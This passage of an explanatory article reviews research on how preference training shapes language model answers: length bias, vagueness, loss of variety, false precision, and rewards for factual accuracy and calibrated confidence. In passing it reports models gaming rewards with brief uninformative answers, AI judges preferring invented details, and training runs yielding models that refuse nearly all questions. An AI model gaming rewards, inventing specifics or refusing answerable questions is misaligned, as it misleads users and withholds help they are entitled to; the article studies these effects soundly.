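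The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. Models trained on UltraFeedback, an AI-judged dataset that emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions, put more weight on information. Those trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasizes harmlessness as well as helpfulness, put more weight on kindness. If models behave like the people in the original experiments, data like HH-RLHF could encourage vaguer answers to awkward questions, though the reported weights don't show how often the models chose phrases like "not amazing".

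The starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did with both datasets and both methods, and training on the same preferences didn't make the two models converge.

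## Length, detail and sameness after preference training

Preference training usually makes answers longer. This is unsurprising, since raters chose the more verbose answer in 58–68% of pairs in the audited datasets. But longer answers aren't necessarily more informative. Asked for a bridge's date, an assistant that used to reply "1937" might now add the bridge's span and its engineer's name, or it might add that the bridge has long served its community.

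### Training on length alone

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of RLHF's apparent success comes from length. They trained Llama 7B models on three datasets: WebGPT (people's judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (upvotes on technical questions) and RLCD (conversations with automatically generated preferences). They grouped answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide and compared reward scores within each band before and after RLHF. Any improvement not due to length should raise scores within the bands.

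They also ran RLHF with a reward that ignored content. It was 1 − |length/target − 1|, which is highest when the answer has exactly the target length. Language models simulating human raters then compared each trained model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from:

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate, ordinary RLHF | Win rate, length reward only |
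|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same length band. The figure was 15% in a run with a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept lengths closer together. Either way, a reward that did not depend on content did about as well as one learned from preferences.

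The simulated raters probably favour length, but that can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight WebGPT answers from the fine-tuned model, the average length was 141 tokens and the win rate was 48%. The model trained on the length reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty made the difference, because repetitive text would take the model far from its starting point, so it had to lengthen its answers by describing more. Without the penalty, the answers were longer, but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. A reward for length can therefore add content that nobody asked for. The experiment didn't measure whether that content was exact or true.

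The researchers traced the problem mainly to the reward models. The preference labels favored the longer answer in only 56–63% of pairs, depending on the dataset. But among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward was 0.55 to 0.72. When a reward model was confidently wrong about a pair, it had usually picked the longer answer.

RLHF didn't always make answers longer. When the researchers balanced the Stack data so that longer answers had no overall advantage, the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before RLHF, and won 57% of comparisons with answers from ordinary RLHF. The same fix failed on WebGPT, where the resulting reward model was barely better than chance, and on RLCD, where the reward model still favoured length almost as strongly.

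### Information or filler?

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that judges reward length mostly because longer answers contain more information. They treat the quality a judge sees as the sum of two parts. *Desirability* covers what doesn't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and a civil tone. *Information mass* is the conditional entropy of the answer given the instruction, which in its textbook form is

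H(Z | X) = −Σ p(x, z) × log₂ p(z | x)

Here x is an instruction and z is an answer to it. The formula gives the average number of bits needed to specify the answer to someone who already knows the instruction. Hu and colleagues estimate this number with a related formula that John von Neumann devised for matrices.

GPT-4 answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a standard test for comparing assistants, in three ways. For the original answers, it was given no extra instruction. For the concise ones, it was told to give only the most crucial points, and for the detailed ones, to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly. Information mass was lowest for the concise answers and highest for the detailed ones. As a judge, GPT-4 preferred the concise answer to the original 16% of the time and the detailed answer to the original 66% of the time. For human judges, the figures were 11% and 62%. All 25 of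 them worked in the technology industry and knew about language models, so other users may be more tolerant of short answers.

Two further conditions tested filler. In one, the researchers pasted the same answer three times, adding length but no information. In the other, GPT-4 padded its answers with trivia and unrelated anecdotes, which left their information mass about the same. Both versions lost to the originals more often than not. A strong judge therefore doesn't reward length alone, but a weaker one may, since Llama 3 8B chose the tripled answers much more often than GPT-4 did.

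The padded answers also show why conditional entropy is a poor measure of useful detail. In the bridge example, bits measured how much closer a reply brought the listener to the speaker's beliefs about the date. Conditional entropy measures how hard the text is to predict. "1952" takes more bits than "1937" if the model gives it a lower probability, and a story about the engineer's dog adds bits but no information about the date. Hu and colleagues treat truth and relevance as part of desirability, so information mass alone can't distinguish a well-informed answer from a made-up one.

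It also doesn't distinguish making specific claims from making many claims. An instruction to cover all relevant aspects thoroughly combines breadth and depth, so the preference for detailed answers could come from either. The vagueness tests on reward models have the same problem, because the vague answers also covered more topics.

Adding information raised the win rate only up to a point. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write answers of set lengths, its win rate against the original answers rose from 21% at an average of 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, although the entropy was still rising. They suggest that very long answers become less consistent.

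One of their examples is closer to the complaint about evasive assistants. The prompt asks a yes-or-no question, whether a tweet calling a woman an idiot is offensive. In their printed openings, both answers discuss what offensiveness depends on instead of giving a verdict. GPT-4 preferred the answer of more than 500 words to the one of about 200, while people preferred the shorter one.

### Comparing answers of equal length

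DPO also lengthens answers. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of Tülu 2, an open model, before and after DPO, and found that its answers had grown by 39–45%. They measured the improvement twice, first against GPT-4's ordinary answers and then against GPT-4 answers from the same length band:

| Tülu 2 size | Gain in win rate, ordinary comparison | Gain in win rate, similar lengths |
|---|---|---|
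| 7B | 4.7 points | 3.2 points |
| 13B | 6.5 points | 5.1 points |
| 70B | 8.3 points | 7.0 points |

Most of the gain remained, unlike on WebGPT, where length explained nearly all of it. But the two studies measured different things. Singhal and colleagues decomposed the score of the reward model they had trained against, whereas Hu and colleagues used a separate judge's verdicts. In addition, the length bands were 200 words wide, so some difference in length remained.

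AlpacaEval has another correction, the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if length had no effect. Hu and colleagues argue that this rate doesn't match human preferences closely enough. It gives GPT-4's concise answers a win rate of 35%, but people preferred them only 11% of the time. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because people were judging pairs in which one answer really was shorter, and the correction is supposed to remove the effect of length. Human votes on answers of similar length are more useful. In those votes, people's preference for the detailed version over the reference answer fell from 62% to 56%, so roughly half of its lead depended on the difference in length.

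Controlling for length prevents a model from winning just by writing more, but it doesn't show whether the answers have become more specific.

### Informative but wrong

Judges may prefer an informative answer even when they could tell it is false. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that compare two answers to a question about a picture. In one example, the question was what a park is called. One answer correctly said the picture didn't show the name. The other gave a name and claimed it was inscribed on a bench. The judge chose the invented name, although the same model, when asked the question directly, answered that the picture didn't show it.

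To measure this, the researchers had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the picture. By "informative" they meant how much an answer offered beyond the bare minimum, such as background or illustrations. They then compared how often judges agreed with people when people had preferred the more informative answer and when they had preferred the less informative one:

| Judge | Drop in agreement when people preferred the less informative answer | The same drop after equalizing length |
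|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0 points | 44.6 points |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 52.9 points | 40.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 points | 33.7 points |

Most of the bias remained when the two answers were equally long, so length alone doesn't explain it. The judges also made little use of the pictures. Removing the pictures lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people only from 66.5% to 65.5%.

The size of the drop may overstate how strongly the judges prefer false answers. People may have preferred the less informative answer for reasons other than an error in the more informative one, and such pairs may be harder to judge. But the park example matches the approval model with a rater who never checks, except that this judge could have checked. Access to the picture doesn't help if the judge doesn't compare the answer with it. Zou and colleagues reduced the bias by making the judge first use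 the picture to write a corrected version of the answers, then compare each answer with that version.

If judges of text behave the same way, they would prefer an invented "1937" to an honest "the records don't give a date". That would be a bias toward false precision, whereas the reward models in the vagueness study gave higher scores to broad overviews. Both kinds of answer offer more than a minimal reply.

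### Why familiar text wins

Raters may also prefer typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, cite psychological research in which people found familiar, easily processed statements more likeable and more credible. They tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings and used base models to measure how predictable each answer's text was. The more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. An answer was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated more helpful when its predictability relative to the other answer was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

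In four other preference datasets, base models gave the chosen answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. Those pairs weren't matched for correctness, and GPT-4 rated the answers in one of the datasets. Even in HelpSteer, equally correct answers may not be equally clear. Longer answers may also look more predictable on average because later words are easier to guess. If so, the preference for longer answers would explain some of the effect.

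Zhang and colleagues add this preference to the usual reward:

reward = true quality + α × ln(starting probability of the answer)

A positive α means that raters favour typical text. Putting this reward into the ideal solution for RLHF gives

new probability ∝ (starting probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(quality/β)

where β is again the cost of drifting from the starting model. The exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive, so among answers of equal quality, training makes the likely ones more likely and the unlikely ones rarer. A smaller β strengthens the effect.

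Suppose an assistant always answers the bridge question with a year, and raters can't tell a right year from a wrong one. At first, the assistant gives each year as often as the probability it assigns to that year being right. It says "1937" 40% of the time, one of the other years of the 1930s another 40% of the time, and a year spread over the rest of the century the remaining 20%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them raises the share of "1937" to 90%.

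The assistant still has only a 40% chance of being right when it says "1937". But if its beliefs are calibrated, its overall accuracy rises from 18% to 36%, because it has stopped giving years that it thought unlikely. Typicality bias can therefore improve the answers while hiding how uncertain the assistant is.

The formula shows the direction of the effect better than its size. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at about 0.6. With β at 0.1, that would give an exponent of about 7. But they estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 100-token answer, the effective α is therefore a hundredth as large, and the exponent is only about 1.06.

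Typical text can be specific. People writing about when a bridge opened often give a year, such as "1937", even though "the 1930s" is always at least as likely to be true, so a rater who likes familiar-sounding answers may well prefer the exact year.

### Two senses of "generic"

Critics who call an assistant's answers generic may mean that they rule out little, or that they are the same each time. These are different properties, and an answer can have either without the other. Here are three attempts at the bridge question by four imaginary assistants:

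| | Rules out a lot | Rules out little |
|---|---|---|
| Same each time | "1937", "1937", "1937" | "last century", "last century", "last century" |
| Different each time | "1937", "1952", "1934" | "last century", "in the modern era", "after the railways came" |

Readers can judge how specific a claim is from that claim alone, but they need to compare many answers to the same prompt to judge sameness, which depends on how the model spreads probability across possible answers.

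A model's stories can be very specific and still be nearly interchangeable. Zhang and colleagues asked a model several times for a story beginning "Without a goodbye". In three of the results, a woman called Elara has vanished and her side of the bed is cold. In one of these, she has also left a bookmark between pages 107 and 108 of a half-read book.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measured sameness in character names, using 44,782 stories by 20 models in four languages. With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning the most common names, such as Elara and Elias, mostly made other names common instead.

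The same happens with much simpler requests. According to *Training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 names Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when all the options should have been equally common. However often the model repeats it, "Wednesday" is still a specific answer because it excludes every other day of the week.

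So evidence of sameness can't support the claim that preference training makes assistants vague. It bears more directly on overconfidence, because sameness removes a sign that the assistant is guessing. When ChatGPT gave three different birthdays for Mark Bils, the differences showed that it was guessing. An assistant that answered 22 March every time would have had no better grounds for its answer, but asking it again would not have revealed this.

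### Answers that collapse to one meaning

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) tested how often this warning, disagreement between sampled answers, disappears. Liu sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and grouped similar answers together. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group, so disagreement could not help detect errors. The model's token probabilities still helped slightly on those questions. They indicated less certainty for a random wrong answer than for a random right one 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

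The 40% figure depends heavily on the method for matching answers. Liu's main method compares pairs of adjacent characters, so it detects similar wording more than similar meaning. An embedding-based method gave 79%. The main method's results at other settings are puzzling. A stricter standard for a match should leave fewer questions with a single group, but Liu reports 28% with a looser standard and 55% with a stricter one.

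The comparison between models is more informative, because it applies one method throughout. On 200 of the questions, the base version of Qwen3 14B gave answers that all fell into a single group 1% of the time, and the finished version did so 28.5% of the time. Liu then followed another model, Zephyr, through its training to find which stage was responsible. The rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% (three questions) after fine-tuning and 4% (eight questions) after DPO. Liu concludes that DPO drives the collapse, but the increase after DPO was only five questions. In Tülu 3, the rate after all stages was 0.5%, or one question.

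The spread from 0.5% to 28.5% suggests that preference training doesn't have one fixed effect on variety. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers trained several versions from the same base. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

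| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The two versions went through the same kinds of training and ended with similar variety, but they lost variety at different stages. Think's fine-tuning data came from only two other models, and fine-tuning left little variety for DPO to remove. Instruct's fine-tuning data came from more sources, and DPO had a larger effect. A study of Think alone would therefore attribute the loss to fine-tuning, while a study of Instruct alone would attribute much of it to preference training. A third version, which skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

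The answers became more similar in meaning, but their wording often stayed as varied as before or became more varied. A user who asks the same question twice may therefore get two differently worded answers and mistake their agreement for independent support.

Some of the lost variety was mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on an instruction-following test, but only 38% remained on a set of programming problems. Most of the narrowing on the programming problems therefore came from the model giving fewer wrong answers, as in the bridge calculation.

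Prompting can sometimes recover part of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers, with a probability for each. On a poetry task, the diversity of Tülu 3 70B's single answers had fallen from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after fine-tuning and 10.8% after a later stage, DPO. The new prompt raised it to about 30%, which suggests the model could still produce the alternatives but seldom did when asked for only one.

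Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that models can also vary too much. They compared how often two answers from a model coincide with how often two people's answers do. On survey questions, three of their four instruction-tuned models typically repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people. On programming problems, the ratio for the four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one wrote more varied programs than people did. Further fine-tuning on human answers moved the models closer to the human level, whether they had varied too little or too much. This fine-tuning used imitation rather than preference training, and it worked because the data reflected how often people give each answer, whereas a preference pair records only which of two answers someone liked better.

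## Training for accuracy and for the right level of detail

Bharadwaj and colleagues used counter-examples to repair reward models but didn't train an assistant with the repaired models. Other researchers have changed the reward and then trained an assistant with it, usually to reduce factual errors. Their results also test whether the reward makes assistants vague or overconfident, because if it does, changing it should change the answers.

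One such method, FLAME, keeps DPO but ranks answers to factual questions by the share of their claims that are true. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt it with Llama 2 70B, along with a model trained on ordinary preference pairs. The table shows the accuracy of the facts in generated biographies, as a percentage:

| Preference pairs | Original study, before and after DPO | Replication, before and after DPO |
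|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 → 42.3 | 53.9 → 51.6 |
| Ranked by accuracy on factual questions | 49.5 → 47.9 | 54.6 → 54.2 |

Ordinary preference training lowered accuracy by just over two points both times. Ranking answers by accuracy made the drop smaller but didn't raise accuracy above where it started. The differences are small, the two rows start from different fine-tuned models, and the replication had to use substitute reward models. In the replication, FLAME's answers won only 37.7% of comparisons with the ordinary model's answers, compared with 51.2% in the original study.

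### Rewarding accuracy, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, varied the reward more systematically. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant, fine-tuned it to reason before answering, and then applied reinforcement learning. During training, a program split each answer into claims and checked them by web search. The full reward was

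F/(T + 1) + λ × ln(1 + F) + μ × R

where T is the number of claims and F the number that the search supported. R is 1 if an AI judge preferred the answer to the original model's, and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward factual precision (the share of claims that are supported, not how exact they are), detail and relevance. These are averages over six tests, with GPT-4o judging the final answers against the original model's:

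| Reward | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
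| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The number of supported claims rose under a reward for precision alone, although such a reward might be expected to produce very short answers. Amatya and colleagues point to the 1 in the denominator, which means the "precision" term already rewards length. One supported claim out of one scores 0.5, while ten out of ten score 0.91. An answer with 45 supported claims out of 50 scores 0.88, more than a perfect answer with five claims.

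Adding the detail term produced the best factual precision in the table and many more supported claims, but also the lowest win rate. When the researchers read the answers, they found that general statements, true but less relevant to the question, had inflated both the precision and the number of supported claims. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work weren't readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

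This is the padded bridge reply with no date, and it appeared even though a program checked every claim. Checking catches invented details but also gives full credit to safe generalities. The size of the change is still puzzling, because the detail term added only about 0.002 points for the eight extra claims. Some of the difference between those two rows may be chance variation between training runs.

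Replacing the detail term with the relevance term raised the win rate to 54.4%. Compared with the original model, factual precision was 23.1 points higher and answers contained 23% more supported claims. Fine-tuning alone had raised precision by 10.9 points but cut supported claims to 17.5 per answer, so the increase in detail came from reinforcement learning. With all three terms, a heavier weight on detail gave 88% more supported claims than the original model but pushed the win rate back below 50%.

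The measure Chen and colleagues call relevance is a judge's overall preference, so in this experiment a preference signal made the answers less generic. Combining it with a fact-checker mattered because the judge's verdicts were a poor guide to truth. The reasoning model QwQ 32B won 68% of comparisons with Qwen 2.5 32B, although its factual precision was 13 points lower. People didn't validate any of these results.

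The replication was much less encouraging. Amatya and colleagues retrained the same model with this method on two of the tests:

| Test | Factual precision | Published gain | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 35.8% → 36.9% | 21.2 points | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Factual requests from AlpacaEval | 61.9% → 64.7% | 19.5 points | 20.0 → 18.1 |

The replication attempt recovered about a tenth of the published gains in precision, and detail fell instead of rising. But its budget allowed only 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and it trained a small add-on to the model instead of all the model's parameters. The reward barely rose during the run. These results show what the method achieves on a small budget and don't refute the original result.

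The retraining was designed to make long answers more factual, but it also made the model guess far more often on the short questions in SimpleQA. The original model declined to answer 81% of them and got 15% wrong, while the retrained model declined 41% and got 53% wrong. Nearly all of this change came from the fine-tuning stage, which had taught the model to write long, reasoned answers.

### Fewer errors by saying less

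*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter reward. A long answer earned 1 point if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise. It lost up to 0.2 points if it offered nothing beyond a bare answer, and up to 0.2 for formatting errors.

This reward favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with five claims is entirely correct 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims is entirely correct 36% of the time. Even if the short answer loses the full 0.2 for lack of detail, it averages 0.57 points, compared with 0.36 for the long one.

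The models did learn to say less. Multiplying the reported number of claims by the share that were correct gives these averages per answer for Qwen3 4B:

| Test | Correct claims, before and after | Wrong claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FActScore) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Open-ended questions (LongFact) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

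On the biographies, where the original model was mostly wrong, training removed about ten wrong claims per answer and added a correct one. On LongFact, where 90% of the original claims were right, it removed six correct claims along with two wrong ones. A second model, MiMo 7B, lost correct claims on all three tests. The same reward can therefore remove either false precision or useful detail, depending on how accurate the model was on the subject before training.

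Part of the drop came from refusals, because the trained Qwen model declined about 30% of the biography questions. Models learned to refuse much faster than they learned to answer correctly. On trivia questions, MiMo's error rate fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy hardly changed.

Wang and colleagues describe the brief, uninformative answers as reward hacking. They tried two further remedies. The first rewarded answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge detected the errors in the longer answers. The second rewarded the number of claims directly, which increased it but gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

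With another method, KnowRL, how often models refused depended on the starting model and the training settings as well as the reward. The reward is 2 points for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of being right earns 3p − 1 points on average, so declining is better whenever p is below two-thirds. If the answer "1937" has a 40% chance of being right, giving it earns 0.2 points on average, while declining earns 1. When Amatya and colleagues trained models with this reward, four runs produced models that refused 97% to 100% of the time. A fifth run, which used the recommended fine-tuning and learning rate, produced a model that refused 0.2% of the time.

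Training can cut errors without losing much content. *KuaFu* (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long records of users' behaviour, using a reward that penalized omissions and fabrications and also scored completeness. The share of answers with fabrications fell from 33.5% to 4.5%, while completeness stayed at about 91.5%. The scorer could compare each answer with the full record, but for a question about an obscure bridge, a scorer seldom has a complete list of what a good answer should contain.

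### Rewards for honest confidence

Instead of making the assistant decide between answering and declining, a developer can ask for a confidence level and reward honest ones. This requires a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best average score to someone who reports their true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome. Combined with a point for being right, it gives

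reward = c − (q − c)²

where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 80% confidence earns 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. For the bridge, if the scorer accepts any true date, the averages are:

| Stated confidence | "1937" (40% likely) | "The 1930s" (80% likely) |
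|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| 80% | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| 100% | −0.20 | 0.60 |

In each column, the honest report scores highest. Leng and colleagues' adjustment created an incentive to report 0% or 100%, which the squared term removes. The rule also rewards a model for telling good answers from bad ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% averages 0.36. If it instead reports 90% for half its answers and 30% for the other half, and those figures are accurate, it averages 0.45.

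*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over users with different risk tolerances. Each user wants an answer only when the assistant's confidence exceeds a threshold t, with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1. The user gains 2(1 − t) from a right answer and loses 2t from a wrong one. The loss is therefore t/(1 − t) times the gain, which matches the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests.

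*Beyond Binary Rewards* uses this kind of reward in reinforcement learning. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), *Beyond Binary Rewards* proves that, for a particular class of proper scoring rules, the reward encourages a model both to give its most probable answer and to state calibrated confidence in it.

The restriction to a class of rules matters because under the logarithmic score, which is also proper, a model can earn more by giving a deliberately false answer and reporting no confidence in it. This score adds the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Honestly reporting 40% for "1937" would then earn −0.27 on average, while naming a year that is certainly wrong, with 0% confidence, would earn 0. Under the Brier rule, an honest report earns p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, so a likelier answer always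 earns more.

Two other methods apply the same idea differently. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score in fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and proves that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the confidence value closest to its true chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) also considers the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

None of this teaches an assistant how specific to be, for the same reason that Kalai and colleagues' penalty doesn't. A scorer that accepts any true date gives "last century" a full point, and one that accepts only the exact year gives "the 1930s" 0 at best. A proper scoring rule can teach an assistant how sure to sound about its answer, but not whether to answer with a year, a decade or a century.

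### Setting specificity directly

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) proposed selective abstraction, which edits an answer after the model has written it and needs no training. Suppose the assistant drafts "The bridge opened in 1937 and replaced a ferry", and the developer has set a confidence threshold of 75%.

1. The model splits the draft into two claims, one about the date and one about the ferry.
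2. It states its confidence in each, say 40% for the date and 95% for the ferry. The ferry passes.
3. It writes less specific versions of the date, ending with no claim at all, and states its confidence in each: 80% for "the 1930s" and 100% for "last century".
4. A program picks the most specific version above the threshold, which is "the 1930s".
5. The model combines the surviving claims into "The bridge opened in the 1930s and replaced a ferry."

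With a threshold of 30%, the year would stay. With 90%, the reply would name only the century.

To measure what an edit loses, Goren and colleagues count how many things fit a claim:

information = 1 − ln(number that fit the claim) / ln(number of things of that kind)

In the database they used, about 20,000 of 12.4 million people were born in London, so "born in London" scores 0.39, while "born in England" scores 0.28. Suppose another database lists 10,000 bridges, of which 100 opened in 1937, 1,000 in the 1930s and 8,000 in the 20th century. The year then scores 0.50, the decade 0.25 and the century 0.02. Giving the decade instead of the year keeps half the information, and giving only the century keeps almost none.

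In a small test on ten biographies, the researchers reported both sides of the trade-off for two open models:

| Threshold | gpt-oss-120b: information kept | gpt-oss-120b: unsupported claims | gpt-oss-20b: information kept | gpt-oss-20b: unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.9% | 100% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 92.3% | 76.0% | 62.7% | 80.0% |
| 50% | 83.6% | 70.9% | 46.6% | 75.0% |
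| 80% | 75.8% | 64.2% | 35.9% | 63.9% |

Even with a threshold of 80%, nearly two-thirds of the remaining claims had no support on Wikipedia. Some may have been true, but the models were clearly far too confident, and the method depends on the confidence they state. The method still worked better than deleting doubtful claims. Averaged over five models and the full range of information kept, its error measure was 21% lower on biographies and 13% lower on LongFact.

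The method can also make answers too vague to be useful. When the researchers applied it to advice about a friend who had stopped replying after an argument, a 75% threshold turned a list of possible feelings into "Your friend may be experiencing an emotion."

Jiang and colleagues' method, conformal linguistic calibration, samples 100 answers to a question and counts how often each occurs, so it doesn't rely on stated confidence. It then builds larger and larger sets of answers, starting with the most common one and adding the closest in meaning first. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, it adds 2019 before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often, because a set of neighbouring years is easier to describe. A language model then writes a claim to match each set.

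For the bridge, "1937" might match 40 of the 100 samples and "the 1930s" might match 80. A model can repeat a mistake, so the decade isn't necessarily 80% likely to be right. The researchers use questions with known answers to find how many samples a claim must match to reach a target accuracy. On new questions, the accuracy met the target and stayed close to it. The method guarantees the target accuracy on average over many questions, not for each one.

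Claims that covered more of the samples were more accurate but generally lost more information, and the method controls this trade-off. The number of samples covered is only a rough guide to how much information is lost. Simply telling the model to be less specific worked badly, because it tended to replace names with "someone" or "something" regardless of its confidence.

The researchers also trained models to do this rewriting in one step, in one case with DPO. In each pair, the preferred rewrite had the right specificity for the requested level of confidence. All the trained versions followed the requested level better than the untrained model. Preference training can therefore teach a model to adjust its specificity if the pairs reward it for doing so. The rewrites weren't always sensible, though. When asked to be somewhat confident, one trained model reduced a man's birthday to the year.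 When asked to be confident, it wrote that he was born on "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, let the user choose the share of facts that should be correct. To create training examples, they removed a model's least confident claims from its biographies until each one met the target. The method deletes claims without coarsening them, so it would drop the bridge's date altogether. These are the percentages of answers from Mistral 7B that met each target:

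| Target | No instruction | Instruction only | Instruction and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% correct | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% correct | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% correct | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

The instruction didn't help the untrained model, and even the trained model missed its target more than three-quarters of the time. An answer that is entirely correct also meets the 80% target, so a user who wanted 80% would have done better to ask for 100%. At similar accuracy, the trained model's answers contained slightly more facts than the untrained model's answers with the same instruction. But Gong and colleagues counted wrong facts as well as right ones, so the count is an imperfect measure of useful information.

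### Do these methods only make weak models look reliable?

Jiang and colleagues report that their method made a small model more accurate than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. But they changed the grading to accept less specific answers, while the 38.2% they quote for GPT-4o comes from the benchmark's original grading. The small model hadn't learned any new facts, and GPT-4o would presumably also score higher if it could, for example, answer with a decade.

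An accuracy figure can be even more misleading when it excludes questions the model declined to answer. Amatya and colleagues confirmed that KnowRL's published model improved its accuracy on the SimpleQA questions it answered, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But it declined 93% of the 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Very short answers can also make a score misleading. A method called FAITH had the highest factual precision on biographies because its answers were about three words long.

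These examples are a good reason not to rely on accuracy alone. Coarse answers can still be useful, even from a weak model, since a user who learns that a bridge opened in the 1930s has learned something. A comparison should therefore report both accuracy and specificity. Amatya and colleagues recommend also reporting the number of claims and the refusal rate, and leaving out true claims that don't address the question.

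*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two measures into one score. Its method keeps each claim, replaces it with a coarser version, or omits it, depending on how well the available evidence seems to support it. A supported claim scores 1 point in its original form and 0.6 in its coarser form. An omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported one scores −1.

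For the bridge, "1937" would average −0.2, omitting the date would score 0, and "the 1930s" would average 0.28, so this scoring favours the decade. But if "last century" counted as the coarser version, it would score 0.6, more than the decade. Weighting claims by Goren and colleagues' measure would fix this. In the invented database, a true decade counts half as much as a true year, and a true century about a twentieth as much. The decade would then average 0.20 and the century 0.05.

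Huang and colleagues compared six policies on GPT-5.4's answers to 2,280 LongFact questions. The table leaves out a version of their method with untuned thresholds and an idealized one with perfect information about which claims are supported.

| Policy | Claims kept | Supported | Specificity kept | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the answer alone | 11,705 | 92.3% | 100% | 0.846 |
| Give the whole answer or none of it | 7,365 | 98.3% | 62.9% | 0.607 |
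| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 92.5% | 0.902 |
| Keep, coarsen or delete each claim | 11,085 | 98.7% | 93.8% | 0.913 |

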